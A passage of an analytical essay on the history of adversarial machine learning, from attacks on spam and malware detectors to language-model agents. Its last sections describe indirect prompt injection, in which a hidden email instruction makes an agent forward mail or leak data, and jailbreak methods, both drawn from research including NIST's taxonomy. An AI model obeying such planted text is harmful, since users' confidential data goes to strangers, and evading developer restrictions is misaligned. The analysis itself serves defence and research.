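In the last technical part, Biggio considers whether these attacks are a real security threat that we should worry about. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had found that many adversarial images still fool a network when photographed with a phone. Under the heading "No, we should not", Biggio quotes researchers who found that a network correctly classified most pictures of an altered image taken from different distances and angles, so a car would misread a stop sign only from a small range of distances. Under "Yes, we should", the slides show attacks that other researchers designed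 to survive such changes. Biggio concludes that adversarial objects can exist, but that nobody has yet tested them on a large scale in realistic conditions.

The talk then turns to whether a change has to be imperceptible. A small change may help an attacker go unnoticed for longer, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling case that required one. The question comes oddly late, because under the first golden rule designers settle what an attacker may change before computing anything. Biggio says much earlier that an email must stay readable, but students see dozens of slides of barely altered images before they hear that real attackers may not need such small changes.

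### Exercises and the 2025 edition

Biggio put a web demo between the defences against evasion and the part on poisoning. The demo generates adversarial examples and checks whether they evade a classifier. A lecture from the open Machine Learning Security course at Cagliari, with slides marked 2021, keeps the tutorial's order and many of its slides but adds a practical session with the secml library. A student supplies data, a model and attack settings, and gets back a security evaluation curve. The settings might, for example, allow changes with an ℓ₂ norm of up to 0, 5, 10 and 50. The library can also show which features or training examples influenced a decision.

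This is good practice for the second golden rule, simulating attacks, but less so for the first, because students can't learn from software what a spammer wants or how many words a spammer would change. The slides for the talk and the course include no data on whether students learn more from this order than from another, so the case for it rests on its logic.

For his keynote at RAID in October 2025, Biggio moved the history from the end of the talk to the beginning, under the heading "ML Security Did Not Start in 2014!". He divided the rest into decades: before adversarial examples (2004–2014), after them (2014–2024), and the next one, on language models and agents. He dropped the three golden rules, image spam and the lecture on poisoning, and kept only the grid of attacks from the thirteen slides on the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. He replaced them with material on flawed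 tests of defences, the comparison of attack software, and attacks on detectors of Windows malware and phishing pages.

An audience of security researchers probably needs less persuading that attackers have goals and limits. On the closing slides, Biggio still advises being proactive and links to the course, recorded seminars, and two newer software libraries, one of them for malware. A beginner who saw only the keynote would learn more about why tests fail than about how to describe an attacker.

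### A gap of a few months

The claim that the field did not begin in 2014 is easy to confirm. Besides the papers on spam, Biggio and Roli point to a workshop at the machine learning conference NIPS in 2007, a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* in 2010, and a series of workshops on AI and security that reached its tenth edition in 2017. Their other claim, that researchers on deep networks rediscovered known ideas, is harder to judge. They support it with a timeline, whose main entries are:

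| Year | Security of spam and malware detectors | Security of deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | Dalvi and colleagues, Lowd and Meek: evasion of linear filters | |
| 2006–2010 | Barreno and colleagues: taxonomy of attacks | |
| 2013 | Biggio and colleagues: gradient attacks on nonlinear classifiers, with and without a surrogate | |
| 2014 | Biggio, Fumera and Roli: attacker model | Szegedy and colleagues: smallest changes that cause errors |
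| 2015 | | Goodfellow and colleagues: min-max training |
| 2016 | | Kurakin and colleagues: iterative attack |
| 2017 | Demontis and colleagues: secure SVM for Android malware | Papernot and colleagues: attacks through substitute models; Carlini and Wagner: high-confidence attacks |
| 2018 | | Mądry and colleagues: training that resists many attacks |

The dates are those of publication in peer-reviewed journals and conferences, which puts a year between the 2013 attack and the paper by Szegedy and colleagues. Biggio stressed this one-year gap in Trieste. But Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper online in late 2013, so the gap was only months.

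In the slides for his 2018 talk *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Ian Goodfellow, one of Szegedy's co-authors, calls the two discoveries concurrent and agrees that Biggio's group published first. He adds that the earliest written record he has of Szegedy's work is a 2012 email from Yoshua Bengio. The email suggests that Szegedy did not get the idea from the Cagliari paper, though it does not establish priority in print.

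Goodfellow also explained in a talk that the two groups began with different goals. One was trying to evade detectors, and the other was trying to see what a network had learned. Biggio and Roli repeat this explanation in the survey. It explains why the Cagliari group preferred maximum-confidence attacks and why Szegedy looked for the smallest change.

Biggio and Roli thank Goodfellow for feedback on the timeline, so someone from Szegedy's group had a chance to object to it, though this doesn't mean he endorsed it. The timeline calls Szegedy's result an independent discovery, but in the 2025 keynote Biggio wrote "independently re-discovered". The older wording is fairer if both groups were already at work in 2012.

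Following the gradient was not entirely new in 2013. Biggio and colleagues wrote that a technique Polina Golland published in 2002 had inspired their attack. They also listed other methods that could solve the same problem, including L-BFGS, which Szegedy and colleagues used.

Szegedy's paper was surprising because it showed that an invisible change could make a large, accurate network take a school bus for an ostrich. The earlier 2013 experiments gave readers no reason to expect this. They used small neural networks with a single hidden layer, and anyone could see the changes to the digits. Biggio and Roli later described the altered images as the first adversarial examples on handwritten digits against *nonlinear* algorithms, although the classifier was linear.

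### Three alleged rediscoveries

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), reviewed attacks and defences from several research communities the year before the survey. It helps to test the claims about who found what. It describes the 2013 attack as concurrent with Szegedy's, but credits other people with two of the three ideas that Biggio and Roli say were rediscovered.

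One of these is the surrogate model. Papernot's group had proposed a defence called distillation, a form of gradient masking in which a second network learns from a first network's class probabilities. The group later got around this defence with a substitute network. Biggio and Roli consider that approach essentially the idea behind their 2013 limited-knowledge attack.

The tutorials are right about the principle. But the 2013 attacker knew the type of classifier and had PDF files from the same collection as its training data. Papernot's attacker had neither advantage and used synthetic inputs labelled by the target. According to Papernot and colleagues, this attack made a network trained through the online service MetaMind misclassify 84.24% of the altered inputs, and a later version reached 96% on a model trained by Amazon. The later work therefore showed that an outsider could attack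 a commercial service this way, which the 2013 PDF experiment had not shown.

Papernot and colleagues in turn give the Cagliari group too little credit. They credit Szegedy and colleagues with first observing transferability, and trace the strategy of training a substitute model to Šrndić and Laskov's 2014 attack on PDFrate. Their table of attacks lists the 2013 paper only among those that need full knowledge of the model, although half of that paper's PDF experiments used a substitute. Going by the two papers, however, Szegedy and colleagues were the first to show transfer between networks with different designs.

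The iterative attack with projected gradients is the hardest to call a discovery, because projected gradient descent is a standard optimization tool. Biggio and colleagues presented gradient descent as one of many well-known techniques for their problem, and their contribution was to apply it to evasion. The attacks of Kurakin and Mądry use the same loop as the 2013 algorithm, but Mądry and colleagues added random starting points and used the attack to train large networks, neither of which Biggio and colleagues had tried.

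*Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks on deep learning, credits the 2013 paper with the first gradient-based attack but says it allowed more freedom to modify the data. This is true of the digits, where the changes could be large, but less true of the PDF files. There the attacker could only add keywords, whereas someone altering an image can make each pixel lighter or darker.

Retraining on attacks has the longest history of the three. Biggio and Roli trace it to Dalvi and colleagues, whom they describe as iteratively retraining the classifier on simulated attacks. That description fits Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game better than their main experiment, in which the filter worked back from a disguised message to its possible originals.

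Papernot and colleagues write that Szegedy and colleagues first suggested adding correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training set. But Biggio and colleagues had already proposed training on attack samples in the last section of their 2013 paper, though they did not test the idea. They also cited Globerson and Roweis's 2006 work as an example of a min-max approach, in which a classifier is trained to withstand the worst deletion of its features. This approach is a closer precursor to Mądry's training problem than Dalvi's filter is.

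Deep learning researchers made training on attacks work for their own models. FGSM was fast enough for Goodfellow and colleagues to produce new attacks throughout training, which cut the error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Although the word "rediscovery" suggests otherwise, the Cagliari timeline includes such advances, and it lists Mądry and colleagues' work as the first successful training against many kinds of attack.

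### How others tell the story

Papernot and colleagues also started before 2014. They built their threat model on the Berkeley taxonomy, and their history of poisoning goes back further than the Cagliari one, to Kearns and Li in 1993. Kearns and Li studied learning when an adversary may corrupt each training example with probability β. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε unless β ≤ ε/(1 + ε). An algorithm can therefore guarantee 90% accuracy only if the adversary controls no more than about 9% of the examples. This result makes 2004 a questionable starting date too, although it was a theorem rather than an attack on a working system.

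The threat model in *SoK* covers more of the system than the Cagliari one usually does. It follows data from the physical world through a sensor and software to the model, and from there to an action such as braking a car. An attacker can interfere at any stage. Papernot and colleagues distinguish attackers who can read the training data from those who can alter it, and add *logic corruption*, which means tampering with the learning algorithm. They also argue that availability is ill defined for a model alone but makes sense for a whole system, as when an attacker makes a self-driving car stop and block a highway.

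They also prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. Suppose that the best classifier in some family has an expected loss of L without an attack, and that an attack raises the lowest loss any member of the family can reach by α. If the attacker is present with probability q, then every classifier in the family has an expected loss of at least

L + qα

With L = 2%, α = 10 percentage points and q = 20%, the loss is at least 4%, however the designer trains the classifier. A richer family of classifiers may do better, but Papernot and colleagues warn that complexity has drawbacks when training data are limited. The Cagliari model has no such theorem, though designers who use it also have to estimate q when they decide what share of the test samples are attacks.

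A half-day *Adversarial machine learning tutorial* at the AAAI conference in 2019 followed much the same order as Biggio and Roli's. It drew on both computer security and machine learning, and spent the first 75 minutes after the introduction on evasion in general before moving to deep networks and then poisoning. The tutorials differ mainly in the defences they teach. The AAAI organizers taught a game-theoretic approach that Biggio and Roli consider hard to apply to large data sets. They also held a session on whether models of evasion are valid before the one on deep networks, while Biggio left such doubts for the end. The similar order suggests that teachers who knew the security literature found it natural to start there, whatever they thought about who deserved the credit.

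Later surveys disagree about when the field began. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) agrees with Biggio and Roli that it existed long before 2014, and says that recent writers on deep networks seem unaware of the earlier research. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) calls Szegedy's work seminal, but says that the Cagliari group observed the phenomenon independently and mentions the older research on spam. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) still describes Szegedy's discovery as the beginning of research on adversarial attacks and defences, which may be why Biggio opened the keynote with the correction a year later.

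## Do real attackers behave as the model assumes?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and did not find one. Biggio quoted their paper, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), in Trieste.

### Who needs an invisible change?

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they can submit to a classifier:

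| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that preserves its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | A voicemail that secretly gives a voice assistant a command |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam or malware |
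| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

People who watch an illegal boxing stream will put up with odd cropping, so the pirate can alter the picture visibly. Even attackers who would prefer an invisible change can try a visible one if nothing else works.

Many papers on small changes to inputs mention an attacker who alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues responded with a photograph of a knocked-over stop sign. Knocking a sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

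An attacker may not need to alter any inputs, and can instead submit ordinary ones until the model makes a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the *test set attack*. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network made more mistakes on unaltered photographs than its ordinary counterpart, so this attack works better against the robust network.

Gilmer and colleagues also attacked Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken with changes of at most 0.3 per pixel. They changed only the background of each image, by as much as they liked. People could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing random lines across an image also produced an error after a median of six tries. These attacks don't refute the original result, which covered only changes of up to 0.3, but few real attackers would have a reason to respect that limit.

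Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about the test set attack, and said so in the paper. He thought that the total number of possible errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that designers should choose a model based on how often they expect an attacker to be present. In one comparison, a robust model was worth its loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

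The criticism applies more to the norm-bounded approach than to the security approach. A norm ball permits the same changes in every application, and those changes are closest to the one row of the table without an example. In the attacker model, the designer specifies the permitted changes for each application and can choose any row. Gilmer and colleagues explicitly exempt some earlier work on spam, malware and intrusion detection, and they reprint a spam image from the survey to show an attack made from scratch. Biggio could therefore easily adopt their argument, which supports his first golden rule.

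The exemption isn't complete, though. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would start from a random existing file and change only a few of its features, since they control the whole program. The Cagliari group's tests on Android malware did start from existing apps and count the changed features. The resulting curves show how well a detector copes with edits to existing apps, but not how well it copes with newly written programs.

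### Do they compute gradients?

The attacker model makes the questionable assumption that a rational attacker makes the best attack available. Designers usually use gradients to look for that attack. At a seminar on machine learning security in July 2022, people from industry kept telling researchers that real attackers guess. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence for and against this claim.

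Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector returned uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, which went to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found simple tricks that had been known for decades.

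This is good evidence that simple tricks still work, but weaker evidence that no attackers use gradients. The pages came from near the detector's decision boundary. A successful maximum-confidence attack, the kind that Biggio and Roli expect, would push a page far past that boundary. The detector would then accept the page without expert review, so it could not have been in the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the claim in their title, and they call for forensic methods that could recognise adversarial examples after an attack.

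Attacks on learned models happen in practice. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, found cases of both evasion and poisoning. Biggio and Roli give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users needed no mathematics to teach it to post racist messages, which led Microsoft to shut it down after 16 hours.

More recent papers do not change this conclusion much. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and adds no new evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers may not compute gradients, but notes that they could run much the same search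 by trying random changes and keeping the best one.

The best defence of the attacker model is that real attackers can arrive at the same attack without computing it. A spammer who adds "campus" because it sounds respectable sends the same message as one who has calculated that it has the lowest weight. By computing gradients, a designer can find such words before a spammer does, which is useful even if no spammer ever computes a gradient. In fact, Biggio and Roli describe real spammers as guessing good words from a vocabulary. But the perfect-knowledge curve poorly predicts what guessing will achieve, so a designer deciding what to fix first also needs a curve for a simulated guesser.

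### How much access do they have?

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders can see and change in their systems. They compared the answers with the assumptions in published attacks:

| Attack | Common assumption in research | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
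| White-box evasion | Outsiders can see the trained model and submit inputs | True of 4.1% of systems |
| Black-box evasion | The attacker needs 100 to 1,000 queries (8 of 11 papers) | 36.5% allow no queries, 15.5% fewer than 100, 4.8% between 100 and 1,000, and 15.6% any number |
| Poisoning | The attacker alters 10–30% of the training data (13 of 16 papers) | Fewer than 11% take that share of their data from public sources, and 30.3% take none |
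| Backdoors | The attacker alters 10–30% of the training data (20 of 32 papers) | As for poisoning |

Access to queries tends to be all or nothing. Lowd and Meek's attack on a naive Bayes filter took a median of 261,000 queries with the full dictionary. Only 1.1% of the practitioners set a limit above 100,000, but the 15.6% who set no limit would also allow the attack.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume the attacker has too much knowledge or capability, but they also found that every attack they studied was possible against some of the systems. They asked about data, parameters, queries and outputs, which correspond to the knowledge and capability fields of the attacker model. Their survey is therefore mainly a criticism of what researchers write in those fields, and its percentages could help a designer fill them in more realistically.

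The figures probably understate what attackers can do. Practitioners could report only the access they knew about, and an attacker who trains a surrogate doesn't need to see the real model. About 72% said outsiders had no access to their training data, but a tenth of this group took more than three quarters of their data from public sources, where someone could already have tampered with it. Nearly half of all respondents adapted models that others had trained, which could already contain a backdoor. The sample also leans towards Europe and North America, and a quarter of the respondents did not finish the questionnaire.

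The access practitioners allowed had no measurable connection with their knowledge of AI security. Much of the protection may therefore be accidental, and a company could remove it by opening its model to customers. Grosse and colleagues advise against basing a security assessment on settings so easy to change.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge are worth having, because such attackers are more common. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs' principle, which warns against *relying* on secrecy. A company can sensibly limit queries to keep out most attackers, as long as it also tests what happens when an attacker gets hold of the model.

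### From features to working programs

Even an attacker with full access has to turn a list of numbers back into a file. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the numbers the *feature space* and the real objects, such as apps or emails, the *problem space*. Software can easily compute the features φ(z) of an app z, but it is hard to build an app from a given set of features, because many different apps may have the same features and some combinations of features may belong to no working app.

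For images the difference hardly matters, since an attacker can set every pixel separately. For an app, Pierazzi and colleagues ask the designer to write down four things:

- which changes the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code but not removing it
- what the app must still do afterwards, and which tests would confirm this
- whether it would look genuine to a person who inspects it
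- which routine processing the change must survive

The last item rules out some published attacks. For example, an attacker can make an app look more harmless by having it request permissions it never uses, but a simple program can find and remove these unused permissions before the app reaches the classifier.

Suppose that the best attack in feature space changes the features x by δ. The attacker applies a series of changes T to the real app and gets

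φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Here η stands for the *side-effect features*, which the attacker doesn't want but must add to keep the app working. Suppose a malicious app scores 3, the detector blocks anything above 0, and a harmless feature has a weight of −4. Adding that feature should lower the score to −1. But if its code only runs together with another component that has a weight of +2, the real score is 1, and the detector blocks the app. An attacker who aims well below the threshold can still evade the detector despite such side effects, which is another reason to simulate maximum-confidence attacks.

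Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an attack on real objects can exist only if an attack in feature space exists under the corresponding limits. The reverse is also true if the attacker can produce every permitted combination of features. An exhaustive search over feature vectors can therefore show that a detector is safe, but an attack that succeeds on feature vectors may be impossible to carry out on real objects.

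Pierazzi and colleagues then showed that it is often possible. Their program takes working code from harmless Android apps, along with everything the code needs to run, and inserts it into malicious ones. With perfect knowledge of the detector, and using about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, they evaded both Drebin and its more secure version, Sec-SVM. Modifying an app took a few minutes on average. They only added code, whereas Demontis and colleagues' own attack on Sec-SVM had tended to remove features, which is hard to do in a working app.

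All this fits into Φ, the attacker model's set of permitted changes, and Pierazzi and colleagues describe their attacker's knowledge with the same four components as the survey. But the survey leaves the designer to work out what belongs in Φ, and Pierazzi and colleagues' list makes this easier.

### Tests on commercial detectors

The Cagliari group has also attacked real files. In *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020) copied pieces of harmless programs into malicious ones, in places where they would never run, so the malware still worked. Their program tries many combinations, recombines the best ones, and penalizes added bytes. With 30 queries, and seeing only the detector's verdicts, it cut a neural network's detection rate to 4% and a decision-tree-based detector's to 31%. Some of the strict query limits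 that Grosse and colleagues found would not have stopped this attack.

Demetrio and colleagues then optimized 200 malicious files against the decision-tree detector and uploaded them to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. On average, 46.6 products detected each original file and 34.5 detected each altered one. The effect varied widely between products, with one leading product's detection rate falling from 93.5% to 30.5% and another's only from 83.5% to 73%. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) reports a similar result for the well-known ransomware Petya, whose detections fell from 59 to 40.

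These results show that attacks computed on a surrogate can work on products whose inner workings the attacker has never seen. They also support those who say that attackers can guess. Adding 50 kilobytes of *random* data to each file lowered the average number of detections to 40.8, a drop almost half as large as the optimized attack's. Most of the products that recognised the original files still recognised the altered ones. Demetrio and colleagues point out that the method does not work on detectors that run a program and monitor its behaviour.

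### What an attack costs

Dalvi and colleagues assign a cost to every change and the survey limits how much the attacker can change, but neither counts the attacker's working time. Apruzzese and colleagues also found that, of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars and none included human effort.

Researchers usually measure an attack by the number of queries it needs. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-place team's method. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on optimization.

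An attacker who wants to make money compares attacks by their expected profit, p·v − c, where p is the chance of success, v is the value of a success and c is the cost of trying. Suppose a success is worth $1,000. An optimized attack that works 90% of the time but takes $2,000 of expert labour loses $1,100 on average, while a guess that works 20% of the time and costs $50 earns $150 on average. A rational attacker would guess, so a designer who prepares only for the optimized attack may spend money on the wrong defence.

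But if someone turns the optimized attack into a tool that is used a hundred times, the $2,000 comes to $20 per use, and the average profit rises to $880. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the expense lies in engineering a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious signature, not in the optimization.

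Criminals have paid for such engineering before. Biggio and Roli mention phishing kits, which let people without the skills break into vulnerable websites and hide phishing pages there. Pierazzi and colleagues warn of "adversarial-malware as a service" for the same reason. AI agents that write and test code could make these tools cheaper. The evidence that real attackers keep to simple tricks mostly dates from 2022 and 2023, before such agents were widely used, so it is a weak guide to what attackers find worthwhile now.

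A designer can add costs to the attacker model without changing its structure, by subtracting them from the objective A. Realistic numbers are hard to find because they depend on wages, tools and the price of stolen goods as well as on the classifier.

### The system around the classifier

The classifier is only one of the obstacles between a spammer and an inbox. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook filters spam in four layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The top layers block high-volume attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few messages reach. Yet 78 of the 88 research papers dealt only with deep learning.

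Suppose that each of the four layers lets through 20% of the spam that reaches it. Then 0.16% gets past all of them. An attack that makes the last layer useless raises this fivefold, but only to 0.8%. The real increase could be larger, because a trick that fools one layer may also fool others.

Facebook's filter also doesn't respond immediately, and its response depends on several layers. A spammer whose message disappears may not know which layer stopped it, or whether a classifier was involved. This makes it harder to label training data for a surrogate model. In most simulations, by contrast, attackers get a clear answer to every query.

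An attacker may also bypass the classifier. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues tested a widely used commercial product and found that adversarial examples were not the only method open to attackers (*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, 2020). In Trieste, Biggio asked when adversarial examples are the best means of attack and when an attacker would do better to target another component.

The Cagliari group's 2007 test of obfuscated image spam had already shown how much the rest of a filter can matter. The attacker model lets a designer treat the whole filter as the target. Outside researchers can seldom do this because companies rarely let them see how their systems work, but a company's own engineers can.

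### Threats that nobody has thought of

A designer can fill in the attacker model only with possibilities they already know about. Biggio and Roli admit this in the survey's conclusion, using Donald Rumsfeld's phrase "unknown unknowns". They call unknown unknowns the real threat in many security problems and compare them to zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that defenders have not yet discovered. They concede that simulating attacks in advance helps only to some extent.

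Biggio and Roli suggest that classifiers should detect inputs unlike anything in their training data and, where necessary, refer them to a person. The phishing detector in Apruzzese and colleagues' study worked much like this. Most of the 9,000 pages it passed to people for checking were unfamiliar, and the developers could not have predicted the changes that made them so. But the method works only when the classifier's confidence is low. Biggio and Roli warn that a classifier can be very confident about an unfamiliar input and still be wrong, in which case nobody would check the page.

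Biggio and Roli also recommend checking whether real attackers behave as expected and correcting the simulated attackers if they don't. They wrote this about game theory, but it applies equally to their own model. Such checks would have helped with image spam, but only after the first such emails had arrived.

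## Does the model fit language models and agents?

Biggio and Roli wrote their attacker model for classifiers, whose only output is a label. Many language models now work as *agents*, which use tools such as a mail program or a web browser and act on what they read. In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read while it works for somebody else.

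### A hidden instruction, field by field

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's mail, and one message contains an instruction to forward certain emails to an outside address. The agent may follow it, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. In *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, the attack that Floris and colleagues' web firewall is designed to detect.

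| Field | Entry for the hidden instruction | Does the field carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Security violation | Privacy: an outsider receives confidential mail | Yes |
| Attack specificity | Targeted or indiscriminate, depending on how many people get the message | Yes |
| Error specificity | Error-specific: the agent has to forward the mail | Partly, since an action is not a class |
| Knowledge | That the agent can read and send mail, but not its weights or what the user will ask | Partly, since the user's request is a new unknown |
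| Influence | Test data only, and only part of each input | Yes, for this version of the attack |
| Permitted changes | Any text that fits in an email | Barely, since there is no natural limit |

The attacker who writes the email controls neither the training data nor the user's request. In one of the iCub tests, the attacker also controlled only part of the input, the pixels on a detergent label. But that attacker could see the rest of the picture, while the email's writer has to guess what the user will ask.

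This guess can go into the attack problem. Let s be the developer's standing instructions to the agent, u the user's request, m the attacker's message and a the action the attacker wants. The best message is then the one that works most often across the likely requests:

maximize Σᵤ p(u) · P(a | s, u, m) over all m in Φ

Here p(u) is the probability of request u. Suppose one message works 90% of the time when the user wants a summary and 10% of the time when the user wants help with a reply, while another works 50% of the time in both cases. If users make only these two kinds of request, the attacker should send the first message when more than half of requests are for summaries. The survey's list of what an attacker may know, θ = (D, X, f, w), does not include s or p(u), but a designer can easily add them.

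Error specificity needs a bigger change. A spam message is spam whatever the recipient is doing, so an engineer can label it once. But forwarding an invoice is correct if the user asked for it and a security breach if a stranger did, so the designer has to label combinations of a request and an action. Measuring success can then be simple, because the email was either sent or not. It is much harder if the attacker wants a slanted summary, which Vassilev and colleagues count as an integrity violation, because somebody has to judge how slanted a summary must be for the attack to count as successful.

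The model's limits on what an attacker can change fit language models and agents worst. A spammer can alter only so many words before the advertisement stops selling, so the security evaluation curve can use the amount of change as its horizontal axis. A hidden instruction to a language model doesn't have to persuade a person, and the attacker can put it in a part of a web page that people don't see, so neither distance from an original text nor a human reader's reaction limits what it can say.

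A designer could put the number of attempts on the axis instead. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from failures and a defender may notice them, but the formula shows why a test with one attempt per task is a poor measure of the risk from a persistent attacker. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can do.

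Other versions of the attack are also hard to classify as attacks on training data or test data. Many systems look up documents in a database before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who plants a document there changes no parameters, so by the survey's definition this is not poisoning. Yet the document stays in place and can affect many later users, much as poisoned training data would. Researchers have shown that a single planted document can be enough. An injected message can also contain an instruction for an email agent to send copies of the message to everyone in the user's address book. The survey's attacker chooses a set of attack samples, D_c, but here the victims' agents would keep adding to it.

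### How NIST adapted the scheme

NIST published its taxonomy in January 2024 and a revised edition, AI 100-2 E2025, in March 2025. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They treat *predictive AI*, which includes the classifiers in the survey, separately from *generative AI*, which produces text, images and other content.

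| | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Availability, integrity, privacy | The same three, and enabling misuse |
| Capabilities | Control of training data, labels, test data, the model or the source code; queries | Control of training data, the model or outside resources; queries |
| Knowledge | White-box, gray-box or black-box | The same |

The predictive column stays close to the older scheme. The Berkeley group and the survey distinguished only between attackers who can change the training data and those who can't, while NIST lists six capabilities. An attacker who can add training images but not choose their labels, for example, has a separate entry. NIST also defines availability as timely and reliable access, so sponge attacks, which slow a model down without causing errors, fit better than they do in Biggio's grid.

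For generative models, NIST added *resource control*, the ability to change documents or web pages that a model will read while it works. Attackers use this capability for indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker is a third party and the system's main user is often the victim. In direct prompting attacks, the attacker is the main user and needs only to send queries.

Vassilev and colleagues show that resource control can serve all three of the older goals:

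- *Availability*: the hidden text gives the agent a very long task to do first, or forbids it to use its search tool.
- *Integrity*: it makes the agent misreport a source, or do the attacker's task in place of the user's.
- *Privacy*: it makes the agent send out files that the user has uploaded, or coax the user into revealing personal information.

The new goal, *misuse enablement*, is to get around the restrictions that a model's owner has placed on it. The best-known method is the *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. A separate category is useful because the victim is different, although a jailbreak could also be called an integrity violation, since the model fails to do what its developer intended. When a spam filter fails, it harms the people who rely on it, whereas a jailbroken model does what its user wants and the harm falls on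 somebody else.

The taxonomy uses the survey's vocabulary but not its formula. Like the Berkeley taxonomy, it sorts attacks without measuring them, and puts an attacker who controls one obscure web page in the same category as one who controls a thousand popular ones. To run a test, a designer still has to choose an objective and a limit.

To cope with attackers whose text nobody can limit, Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model exposed to malicious people can and will produce malicious output, and to build the rest of the system accordingly. For instance, a designer can use several models with different permissions, or let a model handle untrusted material only through a narrow, well-defined interface.

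In the formula above, P(a | s, u, m) is zero for every message m if the software does not let the agent send mail to outsiders. The designer then doesn't need to know what the attacker might write, but still has to find every route by which data could leave. An agent that cannot send mail may still be able to leak confidential text by opening a web address that contains it, and researchers have demonstrated such leaks.

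NIST is revising the taxonomy again. Vassilev and colleagues' draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102 E2026, came out on 9 November 2026 and is open for comment until 18 December. It keeps the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge as categories. According to NIST (2026), it focuses on attacks on agents and adds an index for them. It also replaces the 2025 edition's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which doesn't change the scheme.

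### Clear mathematics or realistic attacks

Near the end of his keynote in October 2025, Biggio said that from 2004 to 2024 researchers worked on toy problems with a clear mathematical formulation and made little progress. He said that research on language models deals with more realistic attacks, but that security is "ill-defined" because nobody has a clear definition of alignment, which makes defences harder to evaluate.

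The contrast is slightly oversimplified. "Toy problems" is a fair description of norm-bounded changes to small photographs, but it fits the Cagliari group's work on Android malware and web firewalls less well, since that work had both a precise formulation and a real adversary. Prompt injection against an agent with a short list of tools can also have both. Biggio's description fits jailbreaks better, because whether a jailbreak succeeds depends on what counts as harmful.

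Biggio's own group still treats jailbreaks as optimization problems. An earlier attack by other researchers used gradients to find a string of characters that makes a model agree to a forbidden request, but the string was gibberish and easy to detect. In the keynote, Biggio presented ongoing work on an attack that rewords the request while preserving its meaning, so that the model represents it internally as something harmless. Here the set Φ contains only fluent text with the same meaning as the original request, and the objective resembles the 2013 mimicry term, which pulled malicious files towards legitimate ones. The formula still applies, but no simple norm can ensure that the meaning is preserved, so the group needs a second language model to suggest suitable replacement words.

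Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued for much the same view eight months before Biggio, and in more detail. Their paper first appeared as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. For a machine learning conference in 2026 they gave it a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They argue that research on language models faces problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those of the previous decade, which are still mostly unsolved.

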